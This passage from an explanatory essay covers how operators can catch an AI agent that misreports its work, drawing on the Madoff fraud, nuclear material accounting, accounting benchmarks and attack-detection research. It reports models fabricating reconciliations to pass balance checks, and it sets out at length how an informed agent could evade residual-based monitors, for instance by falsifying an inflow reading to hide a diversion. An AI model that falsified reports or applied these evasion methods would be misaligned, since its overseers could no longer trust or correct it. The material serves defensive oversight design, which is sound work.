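Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and money manager, ran the best-known fraud of this kind. He used some investors' deposits to pay others who withdrew money, and his staff produced records of trades that never happened. The scheme lasted until December 2008. His customers' statements matched the trade records, but real trades would also have left traces in markets he didn't control.

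In 2001 Harry Markopolos, whose own firm had run a similar investment product, took this argument to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). His notes, preserved in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), start from a one-page description of Madoff's strategy. The fund supposedly bought 30 to 35 large US stocks that together tracked the S&P 100 index, then sold call options on the index and bought put options. Selling a call, which gives its buyer the right to buy at a set price, brings in money but gives up gains above that price. Buying a put, which gives the right to sell at a set price, limits losses. According to the description, the fund's calls and puts each covered the same dollar amount as its shares.

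That sentence let an outsider calculate how many options the fund needed without seeing its books. Exchanges publish the open interest, meaning the number of option contracts that exist at the end of each day, and the value they cover follows from

value covered = contracts × $100 × index level

On 2 May 2000 the index stood at 776.75, and there were 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts. The calls covered about $8 billion of shares and the puts about $9.5 billion. Markopolos estimated that the strategy held $3 billion to $7 billion or more, and he wrote in his covering e-mail that journalists believed it held more than $12 billion.

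| Money in the strategy | Share of all existing calls needed | Share of all existing puts needed |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion | 150% | 126% |

Only the last row is arithmetically impossible. For the lower estimates, Markopolos relied on his knowledge of the market. A fund that held a third of all contracts would have been conspicuous, and professional traders would have exploited it. This is good evidence, but it relies on a practical limit rather than an absolute one.

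Madoff could also have answered that he traded options privately with banks, outside any exchange. The finance professor Jayanth Varma discusses this on his Financial Markets Blog. Markopolos argued that private trades on that scale would have exceeded the limits firms set on dealings with any one counterparty, and he asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with the counterparties' trading and operations staff.

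Markopolos also found Madoff's returns too smooth. Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the market fell in 26 of them. In August 1998 the market lost 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. Unlike the count of options, these returns did not exceed any fixed limit, and Markopolos allowed for three explanations: extraordinary skill or luck, real profits from an undisclosed source (such as misuse of orders from Madoff's brokerage customers), or a fraud that paid old investors with new investors' money. He told the SEC that he had no hard evidence of fraud. As with a tank that fails to balance, the missing options indicated that Madoff's story was false but did not establish why.

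Some investors tried to verify the trades. One had the trade records sent straight to its custodian bank, but Madoff's own brokerage produced those records, so this was not an independent check. Another asked to send in outside accountants. Madoff refused, saying that only his brother was allowed to audit the fund, for reasons of secrecy. According to Markopolos's notes, that investor put in more than $200 million anyway.

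The SEC's own failure was simpler: its staff "never verified Madoff's purported trading with any independent third parties". Benefits Canada quotes this finding from a 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reproduces a passage in which Kotz found that the SEC had received "more than ample information" in complaints over the years. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, an independent agency that clears securities trades. A single inquiry to the agency would have shown that he was trading far less than he claimed, and Madoff was astonished that nobody made one.

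Markopolos later described an even easier check to Congress. According to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, he said that investigators could have looked up whether enough shares changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange on the days when Madoff claimed to have traded them. Investigators can make this comparison without the suspect's cooperation, and the suspect would have to falsify a whole market's records to pass it. A company could test an AI agent's purchases the same way. If the agent reports buying 60 tonnes of chlorine from a supplier that delivered 40 tonnes to all its customers that month, the agent's ledger is wrong even if it balances.

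### Accounting for nuclear material

Outside totals are rarely available for what happens inside a single plant, so an accountant has to take measurements there. Nuclear inspectors, such as those from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use, have combined accounts with physical measurement for decades. The plant's operator keeps the books and makes most of the measurements, and the inspectors have to allow for the operator being the adversary. This makes nuclear accounting an unusually close precedent for an AI agent that runs a plant and reports on its own work.

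In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) sets out the central calculation. An operator divides a site into areas and, for each area, compares what the books imply with what a stocktaking finds. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory. Suppose an area that handles uranium powder starts a period with 200 kg, receives 650 kg and ships 640 kg. The book inventory is then 210 kg. If the stocktaking finds 207 kg, MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF would mean the area seems to have gained material.

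How serious the 3 kg is depends on the form of the material. For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. For powders and liquids, the US Department of Energy's glossary page *Material unaccounted for* explains that some MUF is normal because no measurement is exact and processing makes the amounts uncertain. An inspector ought to worry more about a powder-handling area that reports exactly zero every month than about one that reports small gains and losses.

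To judge a non-zero figure, inspectors need its standard error, the typical size of the error that measurement alone produces. If the errors in the four quantities are independent, their squares add up:

σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing))

With standard errors of 1 kg for each stock figure and 4 kg for each flow, the combined standard error is √(1 + 16 + 16 + 1), or about 5.8 kg. The missing 3 kg is about half of that, so it is no reason for alarm.

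Errors grow with the size of the plant, but the amount that matters does not. The uncertainty that the IAEA expects, based on operating experience from the 1970s, ranges from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing, in which a plant separates plutonium from used fuel. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive.

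Suppose inspectors accept one false alarm in twenty yearly balances. If the errors follow a bell curve, the inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. To detect that loss 95% of the time with the same false alarm rate, they would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what the plant processes. A company that overlooks differences of 1% in its AI agent's spending has the same problem, because on a budget of $500 million it would ignore $5 million.

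### How inspectors narrow the gap

Balancing more often helps because less material flows through the plant between stocktakings. In one month the example plant processes about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. If 8 kg disappeared within a month, the monthly test would raise an alarm about a third of the time. This calculation ignores errors in the stock figures, which don't shrink when the period does, so more frequent balancing helps less in a plant with a lot of material in its pipes and vessels. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. Twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Stocktaking also interrupts work. The IAEA therefore supplements the operator's full stocktakings with interim checks.

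Inspectors can also add up MUF over successive periods, which works like a CUSUM test without the allowance for noise. One period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so the intermediate stocks cancel, leaving only the first stock, the last stock and all the flows. Random monthly errors partly cancel too, so twelve errors of 6.7 kg produce a yearly error of about 23 kg. But if a scale always reads 1% too high, its errors all have the same sign and add up to the full 80 kg.

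Constant bias is a bigger problem than random noise, and inspectors look for it directly. They watch the operator calibrate instruments, have the operator measure reference samples that the IAEA supplies, and take samples of the plant's material for analysis. These steps test the measuring system, whereas repeated readings on a faulty scale would all contain the same error.

The IAEA also reconciles transfers of material between sites by matching each shipment with a receipt and comparing the two weights. In its example, the sender declares 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, leaving a 5 kg difference to explain.

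Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which don't depend on weighing. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. The IAEA calls these methods containment and surveillance. Inspectors use them to check whether anything has moved rather than how much is missing, and the result doesn't become less certain as the store gets bigger. If a sealed container held a measured amount last year and the seal is intact, inspectors have little need to measure the contents again. Seals help less while material is flowing through pipes, so the accounts remain necessary there.

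Like any failed balance, a large MUF (material unaccounted for) does not identify its cause. A clerk may have made a mistake, or material may have stuck to equipment or leaked inside the plant, as happened at the British reprocessing plant THORP. The IAEA built its system to watch people and governments, and nobody has published a trial of it against an AI agent that keeps the plant's accounts.

### How well AI models keep books

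Tests of AI models have mostly measured the more basic ability to produce correct accounts. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models bundles of documents from invented companies, such as invoices, contracts and bank statements. In 480 of the full test's 710 records, the documents agree, and the model has to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the final balance sheet. The other 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as a bank statement whose closing balance doesn't follow from its transactions. In those cases, the model should name the contradiction and refuse to produce a balance sheet.

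Tumpati and colleagues scored two versions of each balance sheet, the one the model reported and one that an ordinary program computed by applying the model's own entries to the opening balances.

| Model | Reported sheet correct | Sheet replayed from entries correct | Gap in percentage points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
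| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |

No model reported more than about 46% of the balance sheets correctly. Four of the six often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one, with gaps of 26 to 41 percentage points between the two success rates. A company can avoid most of these mismatches by letting accounting software do the adding. It can also use them as a tripwire, since a program can replay an agent's entries and compare the result with the reported balance sheet without knowing the right answer.

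Passing such a tripwire would prove little, as the other two models show. GPT-5's reported sheets were correct about as often as its replayed ones, yet both were wrong more than half the time. Grok-4.3 had a small gap partly because it wrote only 40% of the expected entries. An entry the model leaves out is missing from both the ledger and the balance sheet, so the two still agree.

Replaying entries also doesn't test whether the documents support them. In a smaller set of 143 records, 52% of Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions to cite correctly lowered this rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while showing the model only the relevant documents lowered it by 26.4. Auditors depend on these citations to trace an entry to the event behind it, so an agent with this error rate would leave a poor audit trail even if its totals were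 right.

### What happens when the agent sees the imbalance

Tumpati and colleagues then tested whether feedback helped the models fix their inconsistencies. A program compared each reported sheet with the model's entries and returned the differences, for instance that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. The model had one chance to revise, without being given the correct answers. For three of the models with large gaps, the share of correct sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. On 45 records where Gemini's entries were right but its reported sheet was wrong, one round of feedback repaired 84%, compared with 29% for choosing the best of three fresh attempts.

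The same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictory documents. The share of planted contradictions they correctly identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller set has only 23 such records, so the falls amount to three, four and twelve records. Gemini's fall is not statistically significant, but Haiku's is hard to dismiss. Tumpati and colleagues explain that a model that has missed a contradiction receives a list of differences to fix, which steers it towards making the numbers agree instead of checking whether the documents do.

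When an accounting check returns an error message, the agent learns what would satisfy the check and may satisfy it without resolving the underlying problem. An operator could keep the benefit of the error message and lose less information by saving the agent's first draft and showing the original imbalance to a person. The rejected tool calls in Agent-C are worth logging for a similar reason. Tumpati and colleagues did not test this.

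In 2025 the company Penrose published an older test, *AccountingBench*, which had AI models close the books of a real business. The test covered one year of the business's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, and the models' work was measured against a human accountant's work on the same books. Penrose reported that when the ledger didn't agree with the bank balance, some models used unrelated transactions to make up the difference. The total then passed the check, even though the explanation for it was false. Agents have also fabricated results outside accounting.

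A monitor that compared only the two balances would have missed this, but one that matched each ledger line with a bank line by date, amount and payee would have had a good chance of catching it. The damage also carries into later months, because each month's closing balance becomes the next month's opening balance.

### Where newer models stand

Newer models do better work but still can't close the books without supervision. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from ten simulated companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 grading criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation. Each model attempted every task eight times. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by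 any model.

These numbers aren't comparable with *AccountingBench*, which used different tasks and a different standard. They probably also understate how well models would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues picked tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. Tasks taken from real companies are not obviously easier, though. *Finch* draws 172 workflows from real e-mails and spreadsheets, and GPT 5.1 Pro, an earlier model, passed 38.4% of them. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) requires the exact entry that an organisation recorded in its real ledger, so an entry that balances but goes to the wrong account counts as an error.

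*Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, a summary by Mercor, the company that made the test, attributes roughly seven in ten failures of the top three models to faulty reasoning. These models rarely failed because they couldn't find the documents. A model might find a discrepancy and then leave it out of its final entry or contradict it. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a report by a programme director as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An entry for that release can balance, and a bank statement doesn't show a donor's conditions, so only somebody who looked for the permission itself would find the mistake.

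Benchek and colleagues describe another case, involving a law firm that sometimes pays costs on a client's behalf. The firm keeps an account for advances it expects to recover, and the task was to reconcile this account with a separate record of advances. Muse Spark 1.1, the Meta model that came second overall, found a balance of zero in both and concluded that the account needed no adjustment. But the firm had booked $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of as advances. The two records agreed because both omitted these fees. The model had found the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that made the fees recoverable. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to trace each bill through to the accounts.

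## What an adversary who knows the checks can still do

The law firm's two records of client advances agreed because both left out the same lawyers' fees. The omission was a mistake, but someone who wanted to hide the fees would have tried to make the records agree in the same way. A consistency check can only find figures that conflict. If a false report agrees with every relation that the monitor tests, the residual is zero, and neither a tighter tolerance nor a longer running total will detect it.

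Most of the attacks described so far were not tailored to the checks they faced. An adversary that knows the invariants, tests and tolerances gets past the checks more often. In Nijsse and colleagues' study, 63% of such an adversary's batches passed the nine-rule screen. An AI agent that has run a plant for months might well know as much, although nobody has measured how much an agent would learn or whether it would use that knowledge.

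### What no monitor can detect

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out where the limit lies for plants that follow linear equations, like the state-space model given earlier. Their adversary knows the plant's equations and its exact state at every moment. Let y(x, u, t) stand for the readings at time t when the plant starts in state x and the adversary interferes in some way u, with u = 0 for no interference. The interference is undetectable if, for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂,

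y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The readings then match those of a plant that started in a different state and ran undisturbed. A monitor that receives identical data in both cases must produce the same result, so better software can't tell them apart. Another measurement might, if it differs between the two cases.

How much an adversary can hide also depends on the kind of monitor. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three.

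| Monitor | What it works with | What an adversary can hide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Static | the readings of one moment at a time | any interference with the plant itself, and false readings that agree with each other at each moment |
| Dynamic | readings over time and the plant's equations | only interference whose visible effects fit the equations at every instant |
| Active | the same, plus a test signal that the monitor adds to the plant | in the worst case, the same as for a dynamic monitor |

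Suppose a tank has two level gauges and somebody opens a drain. Both readings fall together, so a static monitor that compares them detects no discrepancy. A dynamic monitor raises an alarm because it calculates that the level should have stayed constant. The tank balance counts as dynamic here, even with a stateless test, because it links each reading to the previous one.

An active monitor makes small test changes to the plant and checks the readings for their effects. This exposes an adversary who plays back an old recording, since the recording lacks those effects. But in a linear plant the effects of the test changes and of any interference add up, so the test changes shift the readings by the same amount whether or not anyone is interfering. Interference that was undetectable without the test changes remains undetectable with them.

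Identifying false readings is harder than detecting that some are false. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor can always identify up to k falsified channels only if it can detect every falsification of up to 2k channels. If a tank has two gauges and one is false, the monitor can detect the disagreement but can't identify the false gauge. Adding a third gauge lets it identify a single false one, because the other two agree.

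The proofs cover linear plants without noise. Noise helps the adversary, because false readings can then also pass as ordinary sensor error.

Operators can calculate how many devices an adversary would need to control, using methods reviewed in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a standard test model of a power network, an adversary who tampers with one generator must control two to six further devices to leave no residual, depending on the generator. The generator that requires only two is the obvious place for another meter. The count gives no protection against an adversary who already controls everything. Anand and colleagues note that an attack is provably undetectable if the adversary controls both sensors and actuators and has full knowledge of the plant. They call full knowledge a worst-case assumption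 that may not hold in practice, but it is more plausible for an agent that operates the plant than for an intruder.

### Scoring a monitor that never catches anyone

Urbina and colleagues first ran the usual kind of test at SWaT, attacking the acid-dosing stage in several ways, including at random. A simple linear model with a stateful test caught every attack, giving the monitor a 100% detection rate by the usual measure.

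If an informed adversary always keeps the test statistic below the alarm threshold, lowering the threshold only makes the adversary switch to a gentler attack. The detection rate is therefore 0% at every threshold, for the best monitor and the worst alike, so it can't help an operator choose between monitors.

Urbina and colleagues replace it with a trade-off between two quantities. One is the greatest deviation that an undetected adversary can cause per unit of time, such as the fall in pH per minute. The other is the expected time between false alarms:

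time between false alarms = hours of normal operation / number of false alarms in those hours

The average time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a percentage. A false alarm rate of 0.1% means one every 17 minutes if the monitor judges a reading each second, but one every 17 hours if it judges a reading each minute. An operator can compare two monitors by setting both to the same average time between false alarms and choosing the one that lets an adversary do less without triggering an alarm.

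The tank from the CUSUM example, with one comparison a minute, shows where the room comes from. Under a stateless test, each residual can be as large as the tolerance, so after n minutes without an alarm

total deviation ≤ n × tolerance

Under CUSUM, the running total S is at least the sum of the residuals minus n × d. If S has never exceeded the threshold, then

total deviation ≤ threshold + n × d

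With the earlier settings (a tolerance of 15 millimetres for the stateless test, and d = 4 and a threshold of 30 for CUSUM), the limits are:

| Time without an alarm | Stateless test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 150 mm (300 litres) | 70 mm (140 litres) |
| 1 hour | 900 mm (1,800 litres) | 270 mm (540 litres) |
| 8 hours | 7,200 mm (14,400 litres) | 1,950 mm (3,900 litres) |

CUSUM looks far better, but the comparison is fair only if both settings produce false alarms equally often. Neither limit stops growing, either.

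### What the measure showed at SWaT

At the acid-dosing stage, water with a pH below 5 damages membranes, pipes and sensor probes. Urbina and colleagues tested three models of the stage against undetected attacks that each lasted about four minutes. With the best, a detailed nonlinear model, the adversary needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5. With either of the others, a less detailed nonlinear model and a linear one, it needed less than three minutes.

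The better model therefore gave the operator at least two more minutes. That is useful if an automatic shut-off can act in that time, but Urbina and colleagues state that no model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely. Their comparison also covers only settings that produce a false alarm at least about once every two minutes, which few operators would tolerate.

The results for the water tank are more encouraging. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so water spills only if the reported level is more than 0.3 metres below the real one. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes. A stateful test set to give one false alarm every 170 minutes kept the gap below 0.3 metres. A stateless test did so only with very small tolerances, which caused many false alarms.

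One false alarm every 170 minutes is still eight or nine a day from a single tank. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, long enough for only about three false alarms at that rate. Each attack lasted for one filling of the tank, so the result doesn't cover a discrepancy that builds up over several days.

Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic at a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. They couldn't attack it, but they calculated how far an adversary could shift the recorded signals without being detected. The stateful test again allowed smaller shifts. Predicting a signal from its own past and a closely related signal also allowed smaller shifts than using its own past alone, provided that the adversary controlled only one of the two signals. An AI agent that reports both signals could shift them together, so it would gain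 nothing from leaving one true.

### Why it is harder to hide a false command

An adversary who falsifies a gauge chooses the number the monitor receives, so they can be sure it stays within the tolerance. Misusing a pump or generator is less predictable, because the adversary must wait for the plant to respond and other things also affect the response. Urbina and colleagues studied such attacks in a simulated power grid rather than on SWaT, whose pumps could have been damaged. The grid's frequency should stay at 60 hertz, but it shifts whenever consumers switch things on or off. An adversary who can't predict demand has to leave a margin for it or risk an alarm. The simulated adversary knew future demand exactly, so a real one should be able to do less without raising an alarm.

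The control method mattered as much as the monitor. A proportional controller, which responds only to the present error, let the adversary hold the frequency well away from 60 hertz. A controller that also responds to the sum of past errors corrected more strongly the longer the deviation lasted, and the frequency returned to 60 hertz. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden shift of more than 0.5 hertz can irreparably damage generators. The second controller had no such advantage against false sensor readings, because it was correcting an error calculated from those readings.

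An AI agent that commands the pumps but can't touch the gauges has to hide the physical effects of what it does, which is the harder task. The operator loses this advantage if the agent also controls the gauges. The self-correcting controller also helps only if it runs separately from the agent, because an agent that has replaced the controller has no reason to correct its own interference.

### When the deviation has a ceiling

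In the tank example, the possible deviation grew for as long as nobody raised an alarm, but in some plants it levels off. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculated how far an adversary who falsifies every sensor can make a plant's real state differ from the monitor's estimate of it. They found that this difference is limited only if the plant settles down by itself after a disturbance. A heated room settles because it loses more heat as it gets warmer, whereas the level in a tank with pumped inflow and outflow stays wherever the pumps leave it.

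Even when there is a limit on the error an undetected attack can cause, that limit can be high. In one simulated plant, the error could reach 1.22 units in normal operation and 19.37 under an undetected attack, with the alarm threshold set just high enough to avoid all false alarms. The plant had a safety filter, a program that overrides any command that would take the plant out of its safe region. When the filter allowed for an error of only 1.22, the plant reached an unsafe state without an alarm. Allowing for 19.37 kept the plant safe, but the filter had to hold it much further from the edge of its safe region, which may make it less productive.

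Lowering the alarm threshold also lowers the ceiling. In many of 1,000 randomly generated systems, Stafström and colleagues could reduce the threshold by a quarter without a significant increase in false alarms. In the plant above, the same reduction would lower the ceiling from 19.37 to about 15.8. Even a threshold of zero would leave it at about 5, because disturbances keep moving the plant while the false readings prevent the monitor from tracking it.

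### Adding other rules and detectors

Learned detectors need particular care. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) found that three of four published detectors with good scores had not reliably learned the physics of the plant.

One response is to combine rules from different sources. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Maiti, Yoong and colleagues, tested rules mined from SWaT's recordings against five classes of falsified data. The adversary needed only the plant's stored records, not access to the monitor, and an AI agent running the plant would probably have those records. In four of the classes, the share of attack readings that the mined rules missed rose from 5.6% to between 6.5% and 12.2%.

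In the remaining class, the equipment was arranged in a legitimate but unfamiliar way, and the mined rules raised false alarms on 99% of the normal readings. An adversary could exploit this without hiding anything, because operators who receive thousands of false alarms are likely to switch the monitor off.

Maiti and colleagues then wrote nine new checkers from the plant's design. These caught the four classes of attack that the mined rules had partly missed, and raised no false alarms on the unfamiliar arrangement. The plant was in order, so no alarm was warranted, but without one nobody would learn of the interference. The new checkers also can't catch falsifications of devices in different stages if the design doesn't link those devices.

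These results probably overstate how well the design rules work, because Maiti and colleagues wrote the rules after choosing the attacks and with the targeted devices in mind. Still, the two kinds of rule have different gaps, so an adversary facing both needs a falsehood that satisfies both.

*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) adds a second detector, built on a general model for predicting sequences of numbers. It works independently of the first detector and can in practice catch attacks designed to evade the first. But an adversary who knows about both can take both into account when designing an attack, so part of the benefit lasts only as long as the second detector stays secret. An operator could hide it from an outsider more easily than from an agent with access to the plant's software.

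### Warning before the damage

Even if some attacks will always go undetected, an operator can find out when one could do serious harm. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) propose an early warning based on whether an undetected attack could take the plant from its present state to an unsafe one, and how soon.

Their program first calculates how far the plant's real state could be from the estimated state without an alarm. This gives a region around the estimate, which the program has to compute only once. While the plant runs, the program predicts its course for the next 15 minutes in 500 steps and places the region around each predicted state. At the first step where the region overlaps with unsafe states, it calculates a score:

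suspicion = (unsafe part of the region / whole region) × 1 / (1 + steps until the overlap)

If half the region is unsafe four steps ahead, the score is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. If half is unsafe now, the score is 0.5. The program issues a low-level warning if damage could occur within 250 steps (about seven and a half minutes) and a high-level warning if it could occur within two steps.

Azzam and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with two undetected attacks on its sensors:

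| What the attack changed | Time from start to damage | High-level warning before damage |
|---|---|---|
| Level of liquid in the reactor | about 37 hours | about 19 hours |
| Pressure in the reactor | about 18 hours | about 13 hours |

In the second case, the operators were deliberately lowering the pressure, so a monitor that measured only the gap between the reported pressure and the limit would have shown the plant getting safer.

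The warnings came early because the program bases them on the worst case for the real state. For the same reason, the low-level warning was on most of the time before the first attack started. Azzam and colleagues suggest using it only to collect more data, but an operator may start to ignore a warning that is usually on. They tested only two simulated attacks and didn't measure how often the high-level warning would sound in normal operation.

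A high score means that the plant's safety currently depends on the readings being true, whether or not anyone is falsifying them. An AI agent that runs the plant close to its limits to save money would raise the score without deceiving anyone. The operator could respond by requiring a wider margin. The method needs a model of the plant and a definition of unsafe states, and it assumes that the plant settles by itself. The region would have no fixed size for a tank whose possible deviation never stops growing.

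### Does staying plausible limit the harm?

Urbina and colleagues conclude that an adversary has to imitate the plant's normal behaviour to remain undetected, and that the closer it stays to that behaviour, the less harm it can do. Their tank example supports this, since the adversary could not cause a spill without the stateful test detecting it.

The argument is sound for harm that happens quickly, shows up in a measured quantity and lies outside the normal range. It is much weaker for slow harm. The steady 4 millimetres a minute that CUSUM doesn't flag in the tank example add up to 5.76 metres in a day. The attack on the simulated reactor's level took 37 hours, and the monitor raised no alarm. The detection system in *zkSTAR* (2025) doesn't cover gradual degradation over weeks or months, on the assumption that an adversary lacks lasting control of the equipment. That assumption may be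 reasonable for an intruder, but an AI agent that runs a plant is given lasting control.

Regular independent measurements can limit slow harm, because each one shows the full accumulated deviation. The limits given above determine how often an operator needs them. If the example tank can tolerate an error of 300 millimetres, an operator using CUSUM has to measure the level independently at least every 67 minutes, and one using the stateless test at least every 20 minutes.

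An adversary can also cause harm in a part of the system that nobody measures. Anand and colleagues describe a simulated system of seven connected tanks, in which the operator measures only the first but wants to keep the sixth at a set level. The adversary interfered with the supply in a way that kept the first tank within the alarm threshold while the sixth moved far from its target. The adversary didn't have to imitate normal behaviour in the sixth tank, because the monitor received no readings from it. A stricter test on the first tank might have reduced the harm, but a gauge on the sixth would have shown it directly.

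The third exception is harm within normal operation. Suppose an AI agent doses chlorine at the bottom of the permitted range every day, postpones each filter wash to the last permitted hour, buys from the most expensive approved supplier, and reports all of this truthfully. The water and the books both balance, and the residuals are as small as on any other day. Over a year the membranes may wear out early and the company may pay far too much, but no invariant can reveal this because no report was false.

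Part of the remedy is to define such outcomes as harmful in advance. Azzam and colleagues note that their method could treat an expensive operating state as unsafe. A company could also set yearly limits on membrane wear or on the average price of chemicals. Somebody has to decide which results are acceptable, and the limits work only for harms that somebody has thought of. Harm done through permitted actions matters more for AI agents than for the intruders in these studies, because a company employs an agent mostly to choose among permitted actions.

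## Keeping the measurements out of the agent's reach

An agent that has to file a false report to hide something is easier to catch than one that stays within its limits, as long as it can't change the readings that would contradict the report.

An agent that can alter just one of the measurements a check needs may be able to defeat the check. Suppose an agent diverts 5 litres a minute from a tank through a drain that has no meter. The level rises more slowly than the tank balance predicts, so the monitor should raise an alarm. But if the agent can also lower the inflow reading by 5 litres a minute, the prediction will match the level again. Securing the level gauge and the outflow meter doesn't prevent this, because the monitor also needs the inflow reading to calculate the balance.

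### Choosing which meters to protect

Researchers have calculated how many readings need protection in power grids, where a control centre may receive hundreds. A program uses the readings to estimate the phase angle of the voltage at each junction, which describes the timing of the alternating current there. Differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. The program then compares every reading with the flow that the estimated angles imply. In its simplified form, the model is

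z = Hx + e

z stands for the readings, x for the unknown angles, H for the layout and properties of the lines, and e for meter noise. There are more readings than unknowns, so one false reading normally leaves a residual. But if an adversary changes several readings by amounts that fit the model (Hc, for some set of angle changes c), the new readings match a different but possible state of the grid, and the residual stays the same.

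Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. Dán and Sandberg add in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the set needs only as many meters as there are unknown angles, provided the operator can calculate every angle from those meters alone.

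A small grid shows why placement matters. Suppose three identical lines connect junctions A, B and C in a triangle. Only differences between angles count, so the operator sets one angle to zero and solves for the other two. In the linear model, the flow from A to C equals the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The grid has four meters, two of them on the line from A to B.

| Meter | True reading (megawatts) | False readings that still agree |
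|---|---|---|
| A to B, first meter | 10 | 10 |
| A to B, second meter | 10 | 10 |
| B to C | 5 | 8 |
| A to C | 15 | 18 |

If the operator protects the two meters between A and B, an adversary can still raise the other two readings by the same amount without leaving a residual. If the operator instead protects one of those meters and the meter between B and C, their readings fix the flow from A to C at 15, and any other reading for that flow leaves a residual.

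Dán and Sandberg applied this to a standard test grid with 14 junctions and 54 meters, where securing 13 well-chosen meters gives complete protection. They also considered securing whole substations, including all their meters. Securing four substations was enough, but a different set of four left a gap, even though both sets had a protected substation next to every unprotected one. On a larger test grid with 118 junctions and 490 meters, the better of their two search methods required securing 34 substations.

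Protecting only some of the meters can help less than expected. With one of their methods, Dán and Sandberg could protect eight meters in the smaller grid without making the easiest undetected falsification any harder. They note that meters capable of encryption seem to be rare and cost money to install. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a fast approximate way to choose which meters to protect in grids too large to search exhaustively.

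The guarantee covers an adversary who falsifies data in a grid whose layout the operator knows. In the tank example, the agent also opened a drain. To guard against that, the operator has to count the drain's flow as another unknown and protect another reading. The number of unknowns is still a useful starting point for a plant run by an AI agent, because it is the minimum number of instruments the operator has to keep out of the agent's reach.

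### Reading the gauge by another path

A secure gauge is of little use if its readings pass through a computer that the adversary controls. In many power grids, readings from one substation travel through others to reach the control centre, so an intruder in one substation can alter the data of several. Industrial plants have a similar weakness. *Process Skew* (Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues, 2020) describes two networks at SWaT. One carries readings from the sensors to the controllers, and the other links the controllers to each other. A monitor on the second network depends on what the controllers pass on, whereas the separate detector described earlier reads the sensors directly.

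A direct connection also lets the monitor compare the reading it takes at the gauge with the one the agent reports for the same moment. Both come from the same instrument, so they should be identical apart from rounding and delay. This simple test needs no model of the plant and almost no tolerance, so it leaves an informed adversary far less room to misreport undetected than a tank balance does.

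The operator has to pay for extra wiring and a second device at each gauge, and keep the two paths separate. They are no longer separate if both end in a database that the agent maintains, or if the agent holds the password for the second device. Comparing the two copies also can't reveal an error in the gauge itself. If the gauge sticks, both copies contain the same wrong level, and only a second instrument or an invariant linking the gauge to other readings can reveal the error.

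### Hiding a random signal in the commands

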